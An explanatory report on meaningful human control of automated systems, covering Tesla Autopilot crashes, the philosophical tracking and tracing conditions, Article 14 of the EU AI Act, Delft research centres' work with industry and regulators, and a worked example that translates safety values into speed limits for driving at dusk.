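# Bringing research on meaningful human control into standards, certification and product design

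## What meaningful human control means and what putting it into practice involves

An automated system is under meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to people who can fairly be held responsible for it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the phrase into use in 2013. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied the idea to cars, surgical robots, hiring software and other systems that act with little human input. Researchers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, now want to include it in technical standards, vehicle approval and product design.

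### A driver who answers for the car

A fatal crash in Florida shows the kind of problem researchers on meaningful human control have in mind. Early on 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner was driving to work in a Tesla Model 3. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the drive in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The speed limit was 55 mph. Banner set the cruise control to 69 mph at 12.3 seconds before the impact and switched on automatic steering 2.4 seconds later. Together these functions make up Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to watch the road. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force from his hands on the steering wheel. About four seconds before the crash, another car passed in front of a truck at a side road, and the truck then pulled out across Banner's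 lane. Neither he nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, and Banner died.

At 69 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so Banner had at most about 120 metres to see the truck, realise the car would not stop for it, and brake himself. A driver who was already alert might have managed that, but as the NTSB noted, people are bad at monitoring automation, and a system of this kind depends on constant monitoring by the driver. The investigators attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Banner's overreliance on Autopilot. They also faulted Tesla for letting drivers use the system in conditions it was not fit for.

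*Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), a TU Delft interview with the Delft engineer David Abbink, starts from Banner's death. Abbink said that in many crashes of partly automated cars, the person cannot realistically intervene in time. Manufacturers automate what they can and leave the rest to the user, who then absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

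Manufacturers make drivers liable through their terms of use, and the public largely accepts this. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people each read one of five short stories in which a car suddenly asks its driver to take over, the driver fails to, and the car crashes. The driver was either attentive or distracted, briefly or for longer, by choice or because his mind wandered. Participants rated distracted drivers as less aware of the road and therefore less able to avoid the crash. They still blamed these drivers, and lower ratings for ability did not measurably reduce the blame. On a 100-point scale, they gave the car about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and its manufacturer about 56 points less. The study measured how people assign blame in written stories, so it doesn't establish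 whether that blame is fair.

Courts sometimes hold the manufacturer partly responsible, as well as the driver. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for another Florida crash, in 2019. A driver using Autopilot, who was reportedly looking for a dropped phone, killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. A judge has since refused to overturn the $243 million verdict, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*. Tesla's appeal was still pending in September 2026, when Curley (2026) reported the plaintiffs' reply in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*.

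### Origin in the debate on weapons

*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, contains an early use of the term, and later writers usually cite it. Article 36 is a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons. The UK government had just told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, yet a 2011 note from its defence ministry held that an unmanned aircraft firing based on its sensors alone could be legal. Article 36 replied that "human control" was too vague, since people set some parameters of every weapon's mission, even a fully autonomous one's. It argued that control had to be meaningful and cover each individual attack. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive act. Those who assessed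 the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for what followed.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than its definition. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether they meant control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" without defining the phrase. Their letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), has gathered more than 34,000 signatures.

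While diplomats continued to negotiate over weapons, researchers applied the idea to other technologies. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list work on automated cars, truck platoons, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. By 2024 there was enough research for a handbook. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, divide it into parts on philosophy, law and engineering, with a further part on work that spans these fields.

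### Tracking and tracing

Most of this later work builds on one philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which tries to specify the control people need to avoid a responsibility gap, meaning a harm from an automated system for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. A legislator can always name someone who must pay, but criminal responsibility normally requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that legally blaming a person who lacked these is unfair and hard to enforce in court.

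One account of meaningful human control starts from the free-will debate. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for ordinary actions, even though those actions have causes like everything else, when they have "guidance control" over them. This requires the process that leads to the action to respond to reasons. If the person had a strong reason to do otherwise, they would recognise it and act on it across a fair range of circumstances. An agoraphobe who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot make himself go out, does not meet this condition. The process must also be the person's own. Someone who settles a matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome because they chose that method, but a victim of brainwashing did not choose the process behind their actions.

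Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. On the theory they chose, Fischer and Ravizza's, people can remain responsible for a decision they hand over to a machine, provided that the enlarged process still meets both conditions. If responsibility instead depended on a human power to stand outside the chain of causes, any such handover might seem to destroy it.

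The tracking condition builds on the idea of responsiveness to reasons. It requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if things were different. For example, a car passes if it would register a crossing truck and slow down, but would not do so if no truck were crossing. A system can have a good record and still fail. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

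The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or the public rather than the person at the controls. For cars, the two philosophers include the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but exclude a driver's private interpretation of them. People who accept the tracking condition may therefore disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons count. Meeting the condition also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is culpable for that reason.

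Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership of the process into the tracing condition. In philosophy, tracing means holding a drunk driver responsible for a crash he was in no state to prevent, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. They extend the idea to many people and to machines. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for it. Splitting the two kinds of understanding between people is not enough. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

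Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the owner of a car like Banner's is an engineer who knows that it does not brake for crossing traffic and accepts that others will blame her for whatever it does, but still switches the system on along a road full of junctions. Tracing holds, since she understands the car and her own responsibility. Tracking fails, since a truck across the lane is a reason to stop and the car does not stop. Now suppose the software does brake for crossing trucks and follows the traffic rules, but the driver has gathered from the advertising that the car needs no supervision and that the manufacturer is responsible for what it does. The manufacturer's engineers know that the car does need supervision, and assume that the driver is watching. Tracking holds for now, but tracing fails, because when the car meets something it cannot handle, no one will have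 both understood the danger and known that they were responsible for dealing with it.

Banner's own car failed the tracking condition on that road. Whether the tracing condition was met is harder to judge. The owner's manual told him to keep his hands on the wheel and stay fully attentive, and his wife told the NTSB that he was vigilant when he used Autopilot. But knowing the instructions does not amount to knowing how the car would behave at that junction. It also doesn't give a driver more time, which is why later refinements of the two conditions make the ability to intervene a separate requirement.

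### Hands on the wheel, and oversight in law

Operational control means directing a system's movements as they happen, such as by steering and braking a car. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) stresses that meaningful human control can exist without it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, that an automated vehicle unable to deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians could still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. The road's designers would then be the people in control. Meaningful human control can also be missing when operational control is present. Autopilot checked on its driver by measuring the force of his hands on the wheel, but a driver can rest his hands there without paying attention.

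Some critics of autonomous weapons reject this separation. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the moment it happens. Roorda, a writer on military targeting, thinks a commander who follows NATO's procedures before launching the weapon has enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control at a distance, but doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough for the procedures to give them enough control.

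Human oversight, the term that lawyers and standards committees use, is narrower. It refers to people who monitor an AI system and can disregard, override or stop it. The best-known legal version is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems such as those for hiring, credit scoring and some medical uses. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint it in full. The Act calls the party that places a system on the market the provider and the party that uses it the deployer. In plain words, the five paragraphs come to this:

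- Paragraph 1: Providers must design high-risk systems, including the screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
- Paragraph 2: The aim of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that one could reasonably foresee, and especially the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have done their work.
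- Paragraph 3: The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them into the system where that is technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer to take, or does both.
- Paragraph 4: The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits and watch for faults; to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves; to interpret the output correctly; to decide against using it, or to override or reverse it; and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.
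- Paragraph 5: Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. This does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The duty to enable understanding in paragraph 4 covers part of the tracing condition. The article does not cover the other part, that somebody should recognise their own responsibility for the system's behaviour. Nor does it require the system to respond to the right reasons when the overseer is looking elsewhere. A deployer could therefore provide training and a stop button and still leave the overseer in Banner's position. Conversely, the vehicle in its separate lane might satisfy both philosophical conditions with nobody watching it.

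### The instruments

Research findings reach engineers and firms through several kinds of document and decision, which differ in who issues them and whether they are binding.

A standard is a technical document that specifies how to make, manage or test something. A committee of experts agrees on it at a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European committees CEN and CENELEC. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

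A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a particular law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A firm may choose not to follow it, but then has to show by other means that it complies, so the wording of a harmonised standard can matter nearly as much as that of the law.

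Certification means that a body, usually an independent one, examines a product, an organisation or a person against written criteria and issues a certificate. The certificate is only as useful as the criteria. If they require a stop button, the assessor will check that there is one, but may never check whether anyone could press it in time.

Type approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle model meets the rules and may be sold. European countries require it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars instead. When a research result becomes a requirement in the approval tests, every manufacturer must meet it to sell in that market.

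Supervisors' guidance explains how the authority that enforces a law, such as a data protection authority or a financial regulator, interprets that law. Guidance is seldom strictly binding, but firms follow it because it shows what an inspector is likely to ask.

A design method is a procedure that engineers use while they develop a product. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worked in the tradition of value-sensitive design, whose followers turn moral values into design requirements while the product can still change. A firm can adopt a design method without a committee's approval, but it can also drop the method when short of time.

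### The missing guidance

All of these instruments need wording that an engineer can build to or an assessor can check, and researchers have been slow to derive it from the concept of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that policymakers and designers "lack a detailed theory" of what meaningful human control means, and so do not know which regulations and design guidelines to derive from it. They were describing the debate they meant to improve, and they called their own account a foundation. Three years later, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could still list critics who said the concept was ill-defined, ignored the conditions in which people actually operate machines, or gave designers no concrete advice. Abbink conceded in the TU Delft interview that neither Delft nor anyone else had yet translated the theory into practical system design.

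Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, repeats the complaint in 2025 that the concept "does not yet provide sufficient explicit guidelines" for use in safety-critical systems. He adds that the many attempts to make it usable have diverged. He is proposing a new framework, so he has some reason to stress the shortcomings of the old ones. But he comes from the group that has worked on the problem longest, and he names automated driving as one of the fields that have made the most progress.

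## How research centres work with industry and regulators

Delft researchers have been trying to provide the missing guidance since 2017, first through two research programmes and then through a centre devoted to meaningful human control. Their record gives some idea of what such work takes and how hard it is to tell whether anyone has acted on it.

### From research projects to a centre

The project Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems ran from 2017 to 2021 and brought together philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers. TU Delft's *New research project Meaningful Human Control* lists three test cases: cars that either a person or the software can drive, driverless pods, and platoons of trucks. The Dutch research council, NWO, paid part of the cost. The grant number suggests that the money came from a 2016 call, in which NWO (2016) offered between €125,000 and €500,000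 per project and required at least one private partner to pay a share. SWOV's *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a job advertisement from the Dutch road safety institute, lists Toyota, DAF Trucks and the transport operator Transdev among the participants, along with the transport ministry, the vehicle authority RDW and CBR, which runs driving tests.

TU Delft used its own money for AiTech, which began in 2018. The university's *Human control of artificial intelligence* reports a budget of €2 million, half from the Executive Board and half from the faculties involved, with eight postdoctoral researchers for two years. The computer scientist Inald Lagendijk and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven had toured the campus and found that many colleagues working with AI weren't sure how their systems reached decisions or what an error in the input would do. Each postdoc therefore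 had to define human control for one case, find a way to quantify it, and produce a technical application. Lagendijk said he would be delighted with four or five examples of the team building meaningful human control into a technical system.

The programme's later output was mostly written work. Its *News* page on the TU Delft site lists articles, a symposium and a master's student's design for a job-search platform between 2019 and 2022. It also lists the paper by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, which proposes four properties that designers can act on. In its summary of that paper, the university calls the step from concept to engineering practice "far from trivial".

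The group published its research handbook and opened the Centre for Meaningful Human Control at the same event on 1 October 2024. The speakers listed in AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) included Ilse Harms of RDW, Rudi Turksema of the Netherlands Court of Audit and Kim van Sparrentak of the European Parliament. About 100 researchers and practitioners came, according to TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024). Abbink, Cavalcante Siebert and the engineer Arkady Zgonnikov direct the centre.

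The centre looks for partners who have problems with control and responsibility in transport, aviation, energy, healthcare and public services. It also runs seminars, compiles white papers, teaches master's students and gives talks to bodies such as ICTU, a foundation that carries out IT projects for the Dutch government. TU Delft's *Our activities*, which describes this work, names no funder, budget or completed project with a company or authority.

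The centre's researchers have continued to publish since it opened. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) addresses deployment and regulation, and Calvert's framework appeared in the same year. There is much less dated evidence of joint work with industry or regulators. In November 2025 the centre's home page, TU Delft's *Leading the design & development of systems under meaningful human control*, still carried an invitation to the 2024 launch. Perhaps nobody had updated the page, but a company or ministry deciding whether to work with the centre would still have had little recent work to base its decision on.

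### Six levels of uptake

People who claim that research has had influence may mean anything from a footnote to a safer road. It helps to separate six levels of uptake. Suppose researchers show that the force of a driver's hands on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver is paying attention:

1. Cited: a ministry's background report refers to the study.
2. Written into a text: a guidance document advises manufacturers to check where drivers are looking.
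3. Made a requirement: a regulation obliges manufacturers to do so.
4. Tested for: during approval, a driver looks away from the road and the authority checks that the car notices.
5. Changing a design: a manufacturer replaces the force sensor with a camera.
6. Changing what happens in use: drivers look at the road more, or take over in time more often.

Research can reach these levels out of order. For example, a manufacturer might fit the camera before any regulator asks for it. Reaching one level also doesn't guarantee reaching the next, since drivers may learn to satisfy a camera as they learned to satisfy the force sensor.

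A policy document may endorse meaningful human control without obliging anyone to do anything, while an authority that has never heard of tracking and tracing may require much of what those two conditions involve. A fair assessment therefore has to look for both the phrase and requirements that match the idea.

### The claim to have influenced policy

According to the announcement of the centre's opening, the Delft initiatives "influenced key policy documents by Dutch and EU authorities", but the announcement doesn't name the documents. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports that the driving project's methods allowed others to carry the project's findings into a European Commission expert group, the United Nations' work on vehicle regulations and the Dutch law on experiments with self-driving cars.

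The expert group is the easiest of these to connect with Delft. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) is the group's report, and Santoni de Sio was one of its fourteen authors. It contains twenty recommendations for three groups, including manufacturers and policymakers, according to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020). The report's subtitle lists road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility, but not control. A later article about the report, *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021), includes human control among eight themes for further research. Santoni de Sio's membership gave the Delft work a way to influence the report, but doesn't establish that any recommendation is based on that work. The recommendations are independent advice and don't bind the Commission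 or manufacturers.

The timing weakens the claim about the Dutch law. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, gave its opinion on 23 June 2017, according to Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van state inzake het ontwerp van een voorstel van wet* (2018). The ministry had therefore drafted the bill before the Delft project could have produced much. The project's findings might still have shaped later steps. RDW, a partner in the project, prepares and monitors the permits under the rules in Staatscourant's *Regeling vergunningverlening experimenten zelfrijdende auto* (2019).

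However, the minister relied on a different idea of control when explaining the bill to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The minister stressed that a human driver outside the vehicle would monitor every experiment at all times. In the Delft theory, such a driver is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues don't name the UN vehicle regulation that their findings reached. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the negotiations on these regulations. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2020) repeats the Dutch Safety Board's recommendation that the minister get human factors and responsible innovation onto UNECE's agenda. The Board evidently thought that these subjects still needed promoting, well into the Delft project. The recommendation also shows that the subject had other Dutch advocates, who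 used different terms for it. If UNECE's rules now reflect some of the same concerns, that alone wouldn't show that the Delft project was responsible.

A better example of the concept entering an official text comes from outside both programmes. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) presents meaningful human control as a principle, meaning that people should ultimately remain in control and so be morally responsible. The group advises the Commission, and the Dutch think tank HCSS notes that van den Hoven is a member. It finished the statement in March 2018, months before AiTech recruited its postdocs. The concept entered the text through a philosopher's membership of an advisory body. Such a route is much harder to plan than a research programme, though it costs far less.

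The handbook's editors, Abbink and colleagues, make a more modest claim than the announcement. They write that recent international policy documents address some of the same questions without referring explicitly to meaningful human control. Their examples are a Council of Europe charter on AI in the courts and the OECD's recommendation on AI. On the six levels, then, the concept has been written into at least one advisory text. None of the documents behind the general claim of influence shows that Delft's research created a requirement, changed a test or altered a product.

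### Choosing a way of working

A centre can work with companies and authorities in several ways. Few of these arrangements have published budgets, so most of the costs below are rough estimates.

| Way of working | What it costs | What it yields | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | Some weeks of preparation, a room and travel | Contacts, and a list of points on which people disagree | Early on, before the centre knows what an authority needs |
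| White paper | Weeks of writing, once the research exists | A short text that officials can circulate and cite | When a finding is firm and a rule is about to come up for revision |
| Learning community around one use | A part-time organiser for a year or more, and members' time | Shared terms, and practical cases that members would not publish | When several organisations have the same problem |
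| Joint project with industry | Up to €500,000 in public money under NWO's 2016 call, plus the partners' share | A prototype, or a method tried on real equipment | When the question requires a company's data, engineers or product |
| Staff exchange | A salary for months or years | Someone who knows both the research and the organisation | When an organisation lacks skills more than it lacks evidence |
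| Paper written with officials | Months of writing and internal clearance | Wording that fits the authority's procedures | When the authority has a particular decision to make |

Research centres usually begin with workshops. In June 2025 the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, and Utrecht University held a free two-day workshop on the people involved in military AI. It included a public panel that practitioners could attend, according to the Asser Institute's *Who are ‘humans’ in military artificial intelligence?* (2025). Delft had held a shorter event in November 2018, a lunch debate on human control and European values announced in Knowledge4Innovation's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Such events bring researchers and officials together but rarely produce anything an engineer could use, so a centre should decide beforehand who will write the next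 document.

A white paper suits people who will not read a journal article. In 2023, Calvert and two co-authors rewrote one of their articles on automated vehicles for manufacturers, road authorities and regulators, according to TU Delft's *Automated Vehicles*. Writing a white paper takes few resources because the research already exists. However, researchers cannot control whether anyone reads it, and readers have no chance to ask what to do about their own vehicles.

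Joint projects cost the most and can end without a product. The Dutch research organisation TNO took part in one on meaningful control of autonomous systems. According to TNO's final report, *Meaningful Control of Autonomous Systems MCAS Project* (2021), the project resulted in a demonstration in which three AI components navigate a self-driving scenario, partly in simulation. The partners left other scenarios, and the question of whether the system would make traffic safer, for future work. A demonstration like this can convince engineers that an idea is feasible, but an approval authority would need to know how the system behaves in conditions the partners did not choose.

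Staff exchanges take longer than workshops, but they place someone inside the partner organisation. NWO's 2023 call *Samenwerking tussen Mens en (semi-)Autonome Systemen*, on cooperation between people and semi-autonomous systems, includes "industrial and societal doctorates", which link doctoral research to a company or public organisation. Someone who has worked inside an authority knows which form an inspector fills in and who can change it, which researchers seldom learn from a workshop.

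When a decision is near, writing with officials, or at least from what they know, is probably the most useful approach for the effort involved. The driving project came close to this in a paper on driver training based on the views of driving examiners. The examiners knew what a driving test could realistically include, and CBR, which employs such examiners, was already a partner. But officials may only be willing to sign a text that commits their employer to very little.

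### Why research stops short of practice

Studies of how officials use research, most of them on health policy, tend to find that officials can't get hold of relevant work or that it arrives too late, and that regular contact with researchers helps with both problems. The Delft programmes had plenty of contact but still ran into obstacles that any similar centre should expect.

Academic careers depend on publications. TU Delft's *Dissemination*, which lists the driving project's outputs up to 2020, contains seven published articles, five conference papers and dozens of talks, posters and other appearances. The project's researchers spoke to RDW, to driving examiners, to the board of Italian State Railways and at a lunch in the European Parliament. The list has no entry for a contribution to a standard or a regulation. This is hardly surprising, since a postdoc on a two-year contract needs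 papers to get the next job, and committee drafts don't usually carry their authors' names. The 2016 call's criteria included "societal relevance and knowledge utilisation", but NWO applied them when it chose projects, years before anyone could have used the results.

Research projects are also short compared with rule-making. The Dutch experiments law only allows trials, yet more than two years passed between its submission to the Council of State in the first half of 2017 and the permit rules taking effect in July 2019. An AiTech postdoc's entire contract would have fit within that period. In a four-year project, the firmest findings usually come in the final year, when the money is running out and the researchers are looking for other work. A centre can outlast its projects if somebody funds the work between them, and this may be the best argument for having one.

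Companies have good reasons to guard their data. Records of how often drivers fail to take over would help researchers, but they would also help lawyers suing the company. Santoni de Sio and colleagues had vehicle manufacturers among their partners, but they acknowledge that they applied their framework mostly in desk research and simulations, with limited feedback from real-world pilots. They could therefore have given a regulator little evidence of how the framework performs on the road. They mention the pandemic's effect on their driving-simulator experiments and do not accuse any partner of withholding data. They also say that they did not specifically address how institutions would adopt the framework.

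People in different fields also mean different things by "control". Santoni de Sio and colleagues note that the Vienna Convention on road traffic treats control as one operator's ability to steer a vehicle directly. "Controllability" in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, has a similar meaning. An engineer trained in control theory looks for a causal link between controller and machine. The Delft tracking condition does not require a controller to operate the machine at all. Members of a standards committee could therefore agree on "human control" and not notice for several meetings that they mean different things by it.

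The term "meaningful human control" is loose, which helps in diplomacy. Abbink and colleagues explain that states welcomed it partly because it gave them a common language and let them avoid defining autonomy. The handbook also leaves the definition open, which is reasonable for a book meant to collect different perspectives. But a standards committee can't adopt a range of perspectives, so someone has to pick a definition for a particular product and accept that other researchers will object.

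### Who pays, and what they may want

Public funders in the Netherlands often make industry's participation a condition of a grant, as NWO did in 2016. In another field, NWO's *Call for proposals Value from Biomass 2019* (2019) required a private share of at least 30 per cent of the project budget. Holland High Tech's *KIC call*, open for applications in October 2026, requires at least one company in each consortium. Requiring participation makes it more likely that somebody will use the results, but it also brings in firms with a financial interest in them.

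The best evidence on how company funding affects research comes from medicine, where reviews have found that trials sponsored by manufacturers reach conclusions favourable to the product more often than other trials do. Research on meaningful human control may be even more open to this influence. A drug trial can measure whether patients recover, whereas someone who models a car's behaviour has to choose the scenarios, the relevant reasons and the people who count as controllers. Even if nobody falsified anything, a manufacturer would benefit if researchers focused more on how to train drivers than on whether the car should be on that road at all.

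There is no sign that this happened at Delft. Abbink has publicly criticised manufacturers, and a car company would dislike the title of Calvert and Zgonnikov's 2025 paper. Driver training was also a natural subject for a project that included the driving-test authority. But outsiders would find it hard to check. SWOV's list of partners includes Toyota and DAF. The list in AMS Institute's *Who is in control of self-driving cars?* omits both and adds two insurers and the motorists' organisation ANWB. Santoni de Sio and colleagues thank "car manufacturers, legal and insurance firms" without naming them, and their conflict-of-interest entry reads "Not Applicable". None of these sources gives the amount each partner paid.

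Public funders can also have an interest in the results. A research programme that NWO ran with several ministries, including Defence, gave €615,000 to Berenice Boutin of the Asser Institute for a project to ensure that military AI supports soldiers' judgement and never replaces it (Amsterdam Law School, 2019). A defence ministry has more reason to hope that such a project will find a way to do this than to hope it will conclude that a weapon cannot be controlled.

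AiTech avoided the problem by taking its budget from the university. But this meant that no company had money at stake, so none had a particular reason to use what the postdocs produced. For most centres, some outside funding with firm conditions is probably better. The contract should let partners check a draft for trade secrets but not block or delay its conclusions. Researchers should publish their scenarios and measures before they have results, and state who paid how much. Having partners with conflicting interests also helps. An insurer that has to pay for crashes will question assumptions that suit a manufacturer, if both are present when the team chooses what to test.

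## Turning the philosophical conditions into engineering requirements

A research centre eventually has to give its partners requirements definite enough that two engineers checking the same car would reach the same verdict. The two conditions, tracking and tracing, are too general for this. Whoever translates them into requirements makes many of the choices that people will later argue about.

### Values, norms and requirements

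In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, also at Delft, proposed a method for translating values into design requirements, and researchers have since used it in work on meaningful human control. His "values hierarchy" has three layers. Values such as safety or privacy are at the top. Norms, which state what people should do or achieve, are in the middle. Design requirements, which are specific enough to check, are at the bottom.

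*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's summary of a lecture he gave, describes one of his examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare. Two norms that contribute to it are that hens should have enough living space and that they should have laying nests. The norm about space leads to requirements such as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65 per cent of the area.

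Each layer of the hierarchy specifies the one above it and exists for its sake. A floor area of 450 cm², for example, specifies "enough living space" and is required for the sake of that space, which is itself required for the sake of welfare. Reading the hierarchy upward helps a team check a finished list. The team can probably drop any requirement that nobody can connect to a norm, and a value with no requirement beneath it has no effect on the design.

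Each step down from value to norm to requirement is a judgment rather than a deduction. The team has to decide whether the lower item is an appropriate response to the higher one, and whether the lower items together are enough. For example, IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, starts with the value of autonomy and the norm that a system should not steer its users' decisions, and derives requirements to show all the options and the pros and cons of each. Another team could accept the same value and norm and write different requirements without making a logical error.

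Even before that, the team has to decide what the value means. The computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum describes designers who want a hospital records system to protect privacy. They might give each member of staff access only to certain fields. But if privacy means control over information about oneself, the system should by default give access only to the patient. In slides that KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, has put online, van de Poel calls deciding what a value means conceptualisation. He distinguishes it from specification, which makes the value definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions conceptualise human control, but they still have to be followed by a specification.

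Meaningful human control also needs two steps that the hierarchy lacks. Tracking concerns people's reasons, so a team must decide which people. Tracing requires someone who can answer for the system, so the team must name them. The whole translation then has five steps:

1. Name the people whose reasons count.
2. State their reasons.
3. Turn each reason into a norm.
4. Turn each norm into a requirement that someone can measure.
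5. Name a person who answers for each requirement.

Writing down each translation helps a team account for its decisions later, including to people who did not take part in them. When people in Amsterdam tried van de Poel's method on a set of principles for digital technology, one participant suggested keeping this record in a living document online, according to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*.

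The method does not address whether something should be designed at all. When a listener at van de Poel's lecture asked whether someone who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage, he agreed that the question was morally important but said that his approach did not cover it. Similarly, a team can use the hierarchy to specify how a car should drive itself at dusk without asking whether it should be driving itself then.

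### A constructed example: driving at dusk

Suppose a manufacturer wants its car to drive itself on rural roads with a limit of 80 km/h. The figures in this example are invented but realistic. The people whose reasons count include pedestrians, the driver, other road users and the legislator. The first reason to consider is "do not harm people". One norm that follows is that the car must be able to stop before it reaches a pedestrian on the road ahead. To turn this norm into a requirement, the team compares the car's stopping distance with the distance at which its sensors can detect a pedestrian.

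If the car's speed is v, the delay before the brakes act is t and the braking is a, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car travels 11.1 metres before the brakes act and another 41.2 metres while braking, so it needs about 52 metres to stop. Its sensors have a much longer range than that in daylight, but at dusk they detect a pedestrian only at 40 metres, so the car would still be doing about 44 km/h when it reached the person.

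Setting d to 40 metres and solving for v gives 19.1 metres a second, or about 69 km/h. The car must therefore stay below that speed at dusk or not drive itself then. The manufacturer's choice becomes part of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the car may drive itself.

The result looks like physics, but it depends on several choices that people in different departments would normally make.

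| Assumption | Who would probably choose it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect a pedestrian at 40 m | Sensor engineers, from track tests | If they detect someone in dark clothes only at 25 m, the safe speed falls to about 52 km/h |
| Brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² | Brake engineers, for a dry road | At 4 m/s² on a wet road, it falls to about 58 km/h |
| The delay is 0.5 s | Software engineers | With a delay of 1 s, it falls to about 60 km/h |
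| Dusk begins at a certain light level | Whoever writes the operational design domain | If the level is too low, the car does 80 km/h when it can no longer see far enough |

Each engineer could be right about their own figure without anyone understanding how the 69 km/h limit depended on all the figures together. Tracing would then fail, just as it does when programmers understand a weapon but commanders accept responsibility for it. The manufacturer would have to name one person, perhaps the manager who approves the car for use at dusk, who knows the assumptions and what would happen to a pedestrian if any one was wrong. That person must also know that they may be held to account for the decision. If an approval authority had set the 40 metres as a minimum, one of its officials should be able to explain why it was not 50.

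The second option, not driving itself at dusk, is less safe than it sounds, because the driver would have to take over. If she needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes as hard as the car would, she needs about 75 metres to stop from 80 km/h. Unless she can see a pedestrian from much further away than the sensors can, switching off the automation puts the pedestrian at greater risk. A team might never notice this if it started from "the car must not harm people" instead of the pedestrian's reason, which would require it to compare the car with the driver.

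### Ordering reasons from distant to near

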